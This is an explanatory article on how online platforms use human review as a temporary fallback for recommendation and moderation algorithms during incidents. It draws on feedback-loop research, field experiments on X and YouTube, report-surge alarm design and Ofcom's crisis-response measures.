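# Human review as a fallback for recommendation algorithms during incidents

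## What a human-review fallback is

A human-review fallback is a temporary arrangement in which an online platform has people make certain decisions about posts, videos or accounts that software normally makes. Platforms use it when they stop trusting the software with those decisions. This can happen when users upload large amounts of footage after a violent attack, or when thousands of users complain in one day that the platform has wrongly suspended them.

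A platform's recommender system selects and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or share. Its moderation system looks for items that break the platform's rules. People already work alongside the moderation system every day, so the fallback is easy to mistake for ordinary practice.

### How a recommended feed comes about

Platforms differ in the details and publish only some of them, but the general design has four steps.

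Recommendation starts with candidate selection. No platform has the computing power to make a careful prediction about every video for every user each time someone opens the app, so a fast and fairly crude search picks out hundreds or thousands of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows, videos that people with similar histories watched, and items popular in the user's country that day.

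Scoring comes next. A heavier model estimates how likely this user is to do various things with each candidate, such as watching it to the end, sharing it or reporting it. Staff at the platform attach a weight to each action, and in a simple version the score is the weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(watch to the end) + w₂ × P(share) − w₃ × P(report)

Suppose the weights are 1, 5 and 20 (these numbers are invented). A cooking video with probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.001 scores 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.68. A video of a street fight with probabilities of 0.70, 0.08 and 0.01 scores 0.70 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.90. The fight video scores higher, although viewers are ten times as likely to report it.

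Ranking then sorts the candidates by score, usually with some reshuffling so that one account doesn't fill the screen. Filtering removes items such as videos the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked, and material that the user's settings exclude. Many systems also filter before scoring, to avoid scoring items that can't be shown.

Moderation can act at several points along this line. Removal takes an item off the service, so it never becomes a candidate. A platform can also leave an item up but make it ineligible for recommendation. Followers can then still find it, but the filter keeps it out of strangers' feeds. If this lasts only until someone has reviewed the item, it is a recommendation hold. Demotion lowers an item's score or rank. For example, halving the fight's score from 0.90 to 0.45 puts it below the cooking video. A warning screen covers the picture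 but doesn't change the item's place in the feed.

Each of these measures needs something to mark the video as violent and other software to act on the mark. Either step can fail while the other works.

### One flagged video

Suppose a man films a stabbing outside a railway station and uploads the video to a platform. Within seconds a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule, gives the video 0.83 for graphic violence. The platform has thresholds, which are scores above which it takes an automatic action. It removes anything above 0.95 and refers anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, so the video becomes a flagged case, an item marked for a further decision. Engineers call it deferral when a model passes a case to a human instead of deciding it.

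No threshold setting avoids mistakes. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.80, it removes this video at once, but it also removes more videos that are acceptable (false positives). If it raises both thresholds, more violating videos stay up without human review (false negatives).

In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe how Facebook, where they worked, organised its human review, so that they could simulate it. Each classifier flag or user report creates a "job". If a classifier flags the video of the stabbing and two viewers report it at different times, three jobs point to the same video. Attributes such as language, region and suspected violation determine which review queue a job joins. A reviewer with the right skills then takes the most important job waiting, and may mark the video as benign, pass it to a colleague or take an enforcement action such as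 removal.

The route is often less direct. If no available reviewer reads the language, the job moves to another queue. Some videos need checking at intervals, so their jobs pause and reopen later. Facebook measures turnaround time from when a job enters a queue to the final decision, and the video may keep collecting views during that time. Makhijani and colleagues give those views a lot of weight because the harm a violating item does depends on how many people see it.

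Suppose the reviewer removes the video. The man who filmed it can appeal by asking the platform to reconsider. He might say that he posted it to warn others, which could be a valid argument because Instagram permits some graphic content that raises awareness, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025). If the platform agrees, it restores the video, though the warning may no longer be useful by then. The case also adds to the overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the original decision reversed.

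### Incident and fallback

All of that is routine work. An incident is a period in which harmful content or wrongful enforcement rises beyond what a platform's ordinary processes can handle. A large number of bad videos is not by itself an incident, since Facebook acted on 19.2 million pieces of violent and graphic content in the third quarter of 2020.

That limit can arrive suddenly. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a small example with three queues and reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines. Moving one queue to the Texas team raised the share of available reviewer time spent on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). The exact ratio probably would not carry over to a real emergency, but the general pattern is familiar from queueing theory. When reviewers are already busy nearly all the time, a little extra work adds a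 lot of waiting.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, uses the narrower term "crisis". Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Services Caught By The OSA Need A Crisis Response Protocol, Says Ofcom*, requires an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in illegal content, or content harmful to children, helped to cause the situation or results from it. In *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026), Ofcom gives the riots after the 2024 Southport murders as an example and justifies separate measures on the grounds that usual moderation "may not be sufficient" at such times. A wave of mistaken suspensions can be an incident, but it would not normally qualify as a crisis, however many people lost their accounts.

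A fallback is a temporary arrangement that replaces an automated decision with a slower or simpler one while the platform does not trust the automation. In a human-review fallback, a person makes the slower decision. The arrangement has to be temporary because one that never ends is a new policy. Ofcom's recommended crisis protocols end when the crisis does or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and anything longer becomes business as usual. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith, gives 2 November 2026 as the date these measures take effect. The measures are not compulsory in themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* explains that a platform may do something else if it can show that the alternative works equally well. A crisis protocol also does not have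 to include a human-review fallback, because the platform identifies its own systems and processes for managing the risk.

Incidents come in two kinds, which call for opposite precautions. When harmful content spreads, the platform's errors are mostly false negatives. The harm signals (measurements taken as evidence of rising harm) include user reports, classifier hits and police warnings, and the cautious step is to keep an item out of feeds until a person has cleared it. When the platform's own enforcement goes wrong, the errors are false positives, as when an updated classifier starts suspending people over family photographs. The sign of trouble is a rise in appeals, and the cautious step is to delay or lift the punishment until a person has confirmed it.

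A platform can also turn one kind into the other. If it lowers its removal thresholds in the first hours of a riot, it will remove more incitement and probably more news footage too. The journalists' appeals may then go to the same reviewers who are still handling content from the riot.

### What the fallback is not

Routine moderation also uses many human reviewers. Facebook sent them the "ambiguous content" that computers classify unreliably. Whether a post bullies someone, for instance, can depend on context that a model lacks. Sending such cases to people is part of the system's normal design. In a fallback, the platform temporarily gives people decisions that the software would otherwise have made alone, then returns those decisions to the software once the incident is over.

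By that standard, moderators on permanent call are routine moderation, however urgent their cases. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed that livestreaming services have human moderators available at all times. LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams* reports that the regulator has since dropped the idea because it was "uncertain" that the measure would be effective.

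Engineers can roll back faulty software by restoring an earlier version of the code or the model. The change applies to every item at once, without anyone reviewing individual videos. A rollback is the right fix when an update caused the problem, but it doesn't help with new footage of a real attack, which the earlier version might well have ranked just as high.

Switching to a chronological or non-personalised feed replaces individual predictions with the newest posts first, or the same popular items for everybody. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer users an option that does not rely on profiling them, but as a standing choice rather than an emergency measure. If a platform imposed such a feed during an incident, it would be a fallback in the broad sense, since a simpler decision replaces an automated one, but it wouldn't be human review. A bad video would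 lose the boost from personalised scoring but stay on the service, and an account that posts every ten minutes would gain prominence in a chronological feed.

A platform might do several of these things on the same afternoon, but they are worth distinguishing because they fix different faults.

### The Instagram Reels fault of February 2025

In late February 2025, many users of Instagram Reels, the short-video feed on Meta's Instagram, found it full of violence. SiliconANGLE's *Meta issues apology after Instagram started flooding people's feeds with obscene content* (2025) lists street fights, school shootings, murders and fatal accidents. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* quotes one user who claimed to have seen about 70 murders and more than 100 accidents in a day, a count that would be hard to check. Some users saw the videos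 even though they had set Instagram's Sensitive Content Control to its strictest level.

Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that showed some users content that "should not have been recommended" (Duffy, 2025, *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, CNN). The company did not explain the cause, and PetaPixel reports that it declined to reveal the scale.

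This looks like an incident under the definition above, because harmful material in people's feeds rose well beyond what the ordinary controls were containing. It is harder to call it a crisis in Ofcom's sense, since there was no evident threat to public safety outside the app. Meta described a repair and did not mention handing decisions to reviewers.

Human reviewers might not have helped in this incident. The best evidence is one user's recording, reported by the technology news site TechSpot, in which virtually every Reel in the feed carried a Sensitive Content warning. If that was typical, Instagram had already identified the videos as graphic, and the failure occurred somewhere between the label and the feed. A reviewer would only have confirmed the label. A recommendation hold might not have helped either, because it needs a working filter, and the filter seems to have failed.

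This is an inference from one person's screen, and Meta has not said what caused the fault, so other explanations are possible. If the classifier had been at fault and had passed violent videos as harmless, reviewers would have had errors to correct. Even then, fixing the classifier would probably have come before human review, because the system could have kept promoting unlabelled videos faster than people could watch them.

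After the repair, CBS News still found gore easy to reach on Instagram. Between February and April 2025, it identified more than 600 accounts posting real violence as short meme videos. People who posted such material described a grey market in which gambling sites and pornography agencies pay to place promotions among the gore. This is an ongoing problem for routine moderation and the rules behind it. With the software fault repaired and the violent videos left to routine moderation, an emergency review team would have little to do.

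The fallback helps when a platform lacks a judgement it can trust about particular items, which is a narrower case than "something terrible is in the feed". If the platform has a sound judgement but its software fails to act on it, it needs engineers to fix the software.

### The argument for the fallback

When trustworthy judgement is missing, the case for human review rests on six premises. The premises are worded for cases where harmful content is spreading. For wrongful enforcement, premise 1 would be that automated penalties can pile up faster than appeals undo them, and "the item" in premise 3 would mean the penalty.

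1. Ranking can spread a bad item faster than ordinary checks correct it, since early attention can earn an item more recommendations and so more attention.
2. The platform can notice in time that this is happening.
3. The platform can do something with the item in the meantime, at a cost it and its users can accept.
4. Enough of the right cases reach reviewers soon enough for the decisions to matter.
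5. Reviewers decide those cases better than the machine would have.
6. The burdens, meaning the delays and the mistakes, fall fairly on the people who bear them.

**Therefore:** during an incident, the platform should give those cases to human reviewers until it can trust the automation again.

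## How recommendation feedback loops spread errors

The first premise of the argument relies on a feedback loop. A recommender system is in a feedback loop when its choices affect what users do and records of that behavior affect its later choices. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, gives almost the same definition: a loop exists to the extent that a recommendation component uses data from users' interactions with its own output.

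A feedback loop exists only if the feed influences what people click and their clicks in turn change the feed. A chronological feed influences what people click, but it has no feedback loop because their clicks don't change the order of the posts.

The record can get back into the system in two ways. Engineers can retrain the model on recent behaviour, which may change its predictions about every item. Or the model can stay fixed but take an item's running totals as inputs, such as its shares in the past hour. Retraining a large model is slow, whereas totals can change within minutes, so the totals probably matter more in an incident that lasts an afternoon.

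### Exposure, preferences and labels

In an exposure loop, a video that appears in more feeds collects more clicks, which lead the system to show it in still more feeds, even if nobody's tastes have changed. If the system ranks by total clicks, a video can look popular merely because it had a good position. Clicks per showing are less misleading because extra exposure doesn't help by itself, and the video has to keep drawing clicks at a higher rate than its rivals.

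In a preference loop, recommendations change users' tastes. Someone who is shown street fights every evening may come to like them or get sick of them, and the system then adjusts to the new taste.

The label loop occurs in the moderation system. A classifier learns from reviewers' past decisions, but it also largely determines which posts they see. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) calls this selective sampling and presents a learning algorithm designed to compensate for it. Suppose people start sharing an attacker's manifesto under a coded phrase. The classifier gives these posts a score of 0.2, well below the 0.60 threshold for human review in the earlier example. No reviewer sees them, so nothing in the next set of training data marks the phrase as harmful, and the next version of the classifier will probably score them at about 0.2 as well.

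User reports can break this loop, because they reach reviewers without going through the classifier. But people who share the manifesto approvingly are unlikely to report it. Reviewers could also check a random sample of all posts, though they would find very little that way. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

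When the classifier misses a harmful post, the label loop can therefore leave the error uncorrected while the exposure loop shows the post to more and more people.

### A worked example

Take the video of the stabbing again, and suppose this time that the classifier missed it. In each round the platform fills 10,000 places in the feeds of people near the station, and the video starts with 10% of them. Each time it appears, it is 20% more likely to draw a click than the items around it. After every round, the platform gives each item a share of the places equal to its share of the last round's clicks. If p is the video's share in one round, its share in the next is

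p′ = 1.2p / (1.2p + (1 − p))

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by 1.2 each round. The video starts with a 10% share, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. After six rounds the odds are 0.111 × 1.2⁶ = 0.332, or a share of 25%. After 12 rounds they are 0.991, and the video fills almost half of the places.

The benefit of intervening at round 6 depends on whether the platform freezes the video's share at 25%, which breaks the loop, or removes the video from its feeds.

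| Action after round 6 | Views in rounds 1–6 | Views in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Freeze the share at 25% | 9,200 | 14,900 |
| Take the video out of feeds | 9,200 | 0 |

Removing the video prevents more than two-thirds of the views it would have had over the 12 rounds. Freezing its share prevents only 5,900 views, because a video with a quarter of the places already has a large audience. Even a video that stayed at its original 10% would get another 6,000 views in the second half. There is therefore a case for acting early even without the loop, and the loop strengthens it.

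The result depends heavily on the 20% edge. The video reaches only 17% of the places after 12 rounds if the edge is 5%, but passes half of them by round 6 if it is 50%. A constant edge is also unrealistic over a long run, because eventually no one will be left who hasn't seen the video.

The example leaves out how long a round lasts. If it lasts five minutes, the video goes from 10% to 50% in an hour, whereas day-long rounds would give the platform nearly two weeks to respond.

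### What the simulations show

Most of the theory deals with slower processes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform models users' behaviour without accounting for how its earlier recommendations influenced that behaviour.

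Each simulated user picks one item per round, weighing how valuable the item looks against its position in the list. The tenth item has to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the first before a user prefers it. But users know, on average, 98% of an item's value before they choose it.

The researchers trained recommenders in two ways. In one, they let 50 rounds pass without a recommender, trained each system once, and observed for another 50 rounds. In the other, they trained the systems after ten rounds and retrained them every round up to the hundredth, so that each system kept learning from behaviour it had already influenced. They compared pairs of similar users by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that either has. If two people have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

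When recommendation systems were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than it would have been with ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With repeated training, the effect kept growing for every system except one that recommended at random, and users got no corresponding gain in value. The users who got the least value from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

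This is good evidence that the feedback loop has effects that recommendation alone does not, but it is weaker evidence about incidents, because people watching more of the same films is a different problem from a violent video reaching a million people. Chaney and colleagues also say that recommenders may not change users' underlying preferences, "especially not when used on short time scales".

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens to simulate a feedback loop. The researchers generated recommendations, simulated which ones users would accept, added those to the data and repeated the process 20 times. All three algorithms they tested recommended increasingly popular films. Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes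 moved further from their starting point than men's did. The researchers note that this was a change in how the system represented users, whose actual tastes may not have changed.

They also give a formula for the speed. Let D be the number of ratings already in the data, K the number that a round adds, and θ the amount by which recommended films exceed the existing data in average popularity. One round then raises the average popularity of the data by

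Kθ / (D + K)

If each of the 6,040 users adds one film to the million ratings, K/(D + K) is about 0.006, so each round covers only 0.6% of the gap. Old data slow the loop down. But if 100 people have seen a video uploaded ten minutes ago and 900 more see it in the next round, that round supplies 90% of the system's data on how viewers respond to it. This is a reason to expect faster loops for new items than the simulation found for films, although the simulation didn't test this and its rounds don't correspond to any period of clock time.

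The preference loop has the most developed theory. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike and changes each time the item appears. Interest is weakly degenerate if it keeps returning to ever greater distances from its starting value, even if it comes back in between. It is strongly degenerate if it moves beyond every limit and stays there:

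weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞  
strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Both statements must hold with probability 1. For several items, a combined distance over all of them replaces |μₜ − μ₀|.

The conditions for degeneracy are surprisingly mild. The system has to keep showing the item forever. Weak degeneracy then follows, given a technical continuity condition, if there is a level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising interest and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. For strong degeneracy, one showing must also be unable to change interest by more than a fixed amount, and each showing must, on average, raise very high interest and lower very low interest by more than some minimum.

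A simpler version without chance makes the dividing line visible:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

When b is zero and interest starts at 1, a k of 0.05 makes interest almost double after 14 showings and continue to grow. If k is −0.05 instead, interest roughly halves over the same 14 showings and then dies away. The odds in the worked example follow the same equation with k = 0.2, although they describe a video's share of the feed rather than a user's interest.

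Jiang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 items, five of which appeared at each of 5,000 steps. A system that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn by trial and error, and random recommendation was slowest. Accurate knowledge of the user sped up the shift, so a model that predicts clicks perfectly could be the worst one to have running when the most clickable item is footage of a murder.

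The simulated drift is slow, however. One click changes interest by at most 0.01, on a scale where users start between −1 and 1. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that users of X saw an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, the full run of 25,000 showings would take about five months. The model also treats users as independent of each other, so it leaves out people sharing videos with each other, which is presumably a large part of how footage spreads after an attack.

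The remedies proposed by Jiang and colleagues might even be unhelpful in an incident. They recommend a growing supply of items and continuous exploration, in which the system keeps trying items whose appeal it doesn't yet know. One of the algorithms that slowed the drift prioritizes items it has never shown. Just after an attack, those would include new footage that nobody has reviewed.

### Evidence from Twitter and X

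It is hard to tell what a recommender causes on a real platform. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting such clicks led to estimates that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. A useful study needs a comparison with what people would have seen or done without the recommendations.

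Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with its chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order.

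The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), which is evidence against the claim that the algorithm simply gave people what they would have chosen.

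The tilt was already there in the first ten tweets, though a single snapshot can't measure whether it grows from one round to the next. If a violent event produces thousands of angry posts in an hour, a system with this tilt would presumably favour them within that hour. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may also understate the long-run effect, because the algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what authors write, and both affect the chronological timeline.

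Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of posts on X through a browser extension that 1,256 American users installed in the summer of 2024. The extension used a language model to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

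People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Answers to questions inside the feed showed more immediate effects. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. The emotional differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

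Those in-feed answers are some of the best evidence that changes in ranking can affect people during an incident, before any slow change in their views. They don't show that X's own loop was raising hostile posts. The researchers think it probably was, because political posts drew more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which would suggest a boost for politics generally, and not for hostility in particular, if engagement alone drove the ranking. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with Milli and colleagues, who did find a difference between the tweets the algorithm selected and the chronological ones. The platform's code and its owners' priorities had changed over those 18 months, which may explain the mismatch, or the two teams' definitions of hostility may differ too much to compare.

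*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent field experiment on X, which randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11. Partisanship and hostility towards the other party didn't detectably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effects among people who had been using it, which matters for a temporary fallback.

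The explanation seems to be that the algorithm introduced people to accounts they then followed. Of the users who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm stopped choosing the posts they saw. This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Turning off a feedback loop may leave part of its effect in the list of accounts a person follows.

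This suggests that a recommendation hold is more useful early in an incident. If an account gains 50,000 followers from one video in its first hour, those followers can still see its next video even if a hold keeps it out of strangers' feeds. The evidence for this is only indirect, because Gauthier and colleagues studied seven weeks of political posts rather than a breaking event.

Newer audits can collect data more often. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which automated accounts browse X's For You and Following feeds. The method computes an amplification ratio, which is the rate at which a type of content appears in For You divided by its rate in Following. If 12% of For You posts and 8% of Following posts are hostile, the ratio is 1.5. The two feeds draw on different pools of posts, so a ratio above 1 doesn't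 isolate the effect of ranking. The method also uses daily rates, which could show that Tuesday was worse than Monday but would average a three-hour surge into the rest of the day.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites news reports that X was moving to a ranking system powered by the AI model Grok in October 2025, and that by November X was also ranking the Following feed algorithmically. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 therefore tested an older system. An audit that treats the Following feed as chronological could now be comparing two ranked feeds, unless the auditors found a way to turn the ranking off.

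### YouTube points the other way

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked what people would have watched if they had left the choice to the recommender. They took viewing histories from 125 real users, 93 of them heavy viewers of far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, with one taking the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion, and one a random homepage suggestion.

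The bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the real person did, the opposite of what would be expected if the recommender were pushing people towards extremes. The difference was greatest for the most extreme viewers. After a person had watched several far-right videos close together, the recommendations were, if anything, even more moderate compared with what the person went on to watch.

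This is serious evidence against the idea that ranking always amplifies the worst material. It conflicts with Milli and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because the baseline was a chronological feed on Twitter and the person's own choices on YouTube. People who seek out far-right videos can easily choose more extreme material than any feed would. The platforms' policies may also differ. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so the results may mainly reflect a feedback loop that engineers had already weakened.

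One part of the experiment ran on a timescale unusually close to that of an incident. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The bots here watched 45,435 videos in an estimated 170,381 minutes, or just under four minutes per video, so 30 videos took about two hours, not counting pauses.

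A large recommender can respond substantially to one user's behaviour in an evening. Here the response was harmless because the bots had moved to moderate videos and the sidebar followed them. The same speed would be more worrying if a teenager had just watched two hours of footage from an attack. But this evidence covers only one person's recommendations, not how fast a new video can spread across millions of people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also scored whole channels, so we can learn little from their results about a harmful upload on a channel with no history.

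### How well the first premise holds up

Whether ranking outruns ordinary checks depends on how long a round of the loop takes compared with how long a check takes.

The worked example can use the turnaround times from the Facebook simulation by Makhijani and colleagues. If rounds last five minutes, the video's share rises from 10% to about 11% in 189 seconds, the average turnaround before one queue moved, and to 20% in 1,343 seconds, the average afterwards. If rounds last an hour, even the slower team gets to the video before its share reaches 11%. Whether the premise is true of a platform could therefore depend on how long its rounds last, even with the same reviewers and videos.

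None of the studies above tracked a harmful item through its first hours, so the premise hasn't been tested directly. A platform could test it by randomly withholding early engagement totals from the ranking of some new videos (harmless ones would do) and comparing their audiences after one hour and after six. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't control what goes into the ranking.

It still seems likely that on some platforms, some items spread faster than checks can catch them. Ranking by engagement favoured angry posts on Twitter in 2023, YouTube's sidebar adjusted to a viewer in about two hours, and a new video has little history to keep its score stable. The YouTube results are a good reason to say "some" rather than "most", and this evidence doesn't support treating every rise in harmful content as a runaway loop.

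The fallback can also be justified if errors don't grow, because a video with a steady 10% of the feed still does harm that a hold would prevent. The feedback loop makes the hold more urgent: in the worked example, leaving the video up adds 2,500 views in round 7 and 4,500 in round 12.

Even without a recommender, a faulty classifier can wrongly suspend accounts as fast as it can scan them, and each appeal takes up a user's time and then a reviewer's. The problem gets worse if the classifier's own unreviewed removals go back into its training data as confirmed violations.

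The turnaround times above don't cover videos the classifier misses, which can keep gaining views until a user reports them or someone at the platform notices a problem.

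## How a platform decides that an incident has begun

A platform has to detect an incident from measurements that always fluctuate. Reports go up on Saturday nights, during football finals and whenever two popular accounts quarrel, and most of these rises need no special response. The second premise of the argument for the fallback is that the platform can notice trouble in time, and to do that it has to pick out the few rises that need a special response.

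Any trigger has four parts. The signal is what the platform measures, such as the number of reports entering a review queue. The baseline is the level the platform normally expects. The alarm level is the value at which someone must investigate. The delay is the time between the start of the incident and the alarm.

### Setting the alarm level

Take a queue that receives 100 reports on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm set at 130. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, the chance that an ordinary day passes the alarm level is

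P(Z > (130 − 100)/10) = P(Z > 3) ≈ 0.13%

where Z is a standard normal variable. One queue would have a false alarm about once every two years, which sounds tolerable, but a platform with 1,000 such queues would have about 1.3 a day.

Now let an incident raise the average to 120 reports a day. The chance of passing 130 on any given day is then 15.9%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.159, or 6.3 days. Other alarm levels give a different balance (the standard deviation stays at 10 throughout):

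| Alarm level | False alarms a day, 1,000 queues | Average wait if reports rise to 120 | Average wait if reports rise to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 23 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 130 | 1.3 | 6.3 days | 1 day |
| 140 | 0.03 | 44 days | 1.2 days |

The alarm threshold hardly matters for a large incident. For a small one, lowering it from 130 to 120 lets the platform detect the incident four days sooner but leaves staff with 23 false alarms to investigate every day.

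The false alarm rate is very sensitive to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is really 15, the alarm at 130 is only two standard deviations above the baseline and goes off by mistake 23 times a day. The number of reports probably varies more in practice than the example assumes, because one video can upset hundreds of people at once. Separate baselines for each weekday and hour would remove some of the variation.

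A platform can also add up small excesses over several days, a method that comes from factory quality control. Each day it takes the running total S, adds that day's reports x, subtracts 110, and resets the total to zero if the result is negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 110)

On ordinary days the total stays near zero. When reports run at 120 a day, it grows by about 10 a day, and an alarm set at 25 goes off after about three days on average. This is half the wait for a daily alarm set at 130, with roughly the same false alarm rate.

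Three days is still far too slow for the video of the stabbing, which in five-minute rounds went from 10% of the feed to half of it in an hour. Counting reports every hour would be faster but would cause frequent false alarms. The queue averages about 4.2 reports an hour, and three standard deviations above that is just over 10, so the alarm goes off at 11. If reports arrive independently, an ordinary hour reaches 11 with a probability of about 0.38%, which is higher than a bell curve would suggest because small counts produce more extreme values. With 24 counts a day in each of 1,000 queues, that gives 92 false alarms a day.

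Setting the hourly alarm at 15 reports brings false alarms below one a day. But if an incident raises reports evenly by half, the hourly alarm has only about a 5% chance of catching it over a whole day, while the daily total would almost always catch it. A platform therefore needs both counts, because the hourly one is useful only for sudden, large surges.

False alarms will usually outnumber real ones. If the 1,000 queues have one real incident between them every 100 days, the alarm set at 130 produces about 130 false alarms for every real incident. It therefore makes sense for an alarm to start a quick check by staff, who then decide whether to start the fallback.

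Requiring two signals to rise together would greatly reduce false alarms. If reports and classifier hits each pass their alarm levels on 0.13% of ordinary days, independently, both would do so on about two days in a million for any one queue, or once every 18 months across all the queues. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the signals aren't independent. The trailer for a gory film, for example, could raise both. The platform would also have to wait for the slower signal, and the classifier might never flag a coded phrase it hasn't been trained on.

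### Comparing the signals

Platforms can choose from several signals, and the earliest tend to be the easiest to fake. The comparison below is rough and would vary between platforms.

| Signal | Speed | Noise | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Minutes to hours, once people have seen the item | High: people report opinions they dislike | Easy, with enough accounts |
| Classifier hits | Seconds after upload | Moderate: films and news footage resemble real violence, and new material may go unnoticed | Harder: someone has to upload material that sets off the classifier |
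| View velocity (how fast an item gains views) | Minutes | Very high: most fast-rising videos are harmless | Fairly easy, with bots or bought views |
| News reports | Usually hours | Low for major events, but they may not reveal what is on the platform | Hard, though hoaxes do get published |
| Police information | Before any post, or days later | Low in volume, but a threat may come to nothing | Hard for the public; the police may also have their own priorities |

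People can exploit the first row by coordinating their reports. In the system that Makhijani and colleagues described at Facebook, each report creates its own job. If 300 people in a chat group agreed to report one video by a journalist they dislike, the queue in the example would jump from 100 reports to 400, although all the new reports would be about the same video. A recommendation hold that started automatically at that point would give the group what it wanted.

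Counting reported videos instead of reports would defeat this tactic, but it would also hide a real emergency in which thousands of people honestly report one terrible video. The platform could instead look at who is reporting. Reports from people who came across the video in their feeds and whose earlier reports proved correct are better evidence than reports from 300 accounts that all arrived through the same link. These checks take little time because the platform already has the viewing records.

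A group willing to wait could manipulate the baseline instead. If the platform calculates it from the past month's reports, a few dozen false reports a day will gradually raise it, and the alarm level with it, until a real surge no longer stands out.

View velocity is a poor sign of harm, but it helps a platform judge urgency because it shows how many people will see an item while the platform is deciding. A suspicious video with 40 views can wait for a second signal, but one that gains 40,000 views an hour probably can't.

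### Ofcom's crisis measures

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, asks certain platforms to write down in advance how they will decide that an incident has begun. It covers user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post. The main measures apply to large services with at least a medium risk of the relevant harms and to services of any size with a high risk.

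Ofcom's definition of a crisis, given earlier, links a serious threat to public safety with a significant increase in relevant content. The increase can come before the threat or after it, as in Ofcom's example of a livestreamed terrorist attack that leads to a surge of illegal posts. The threat can be local or regional, and an event abroad counts if it seriously threatens public safety in the UK.

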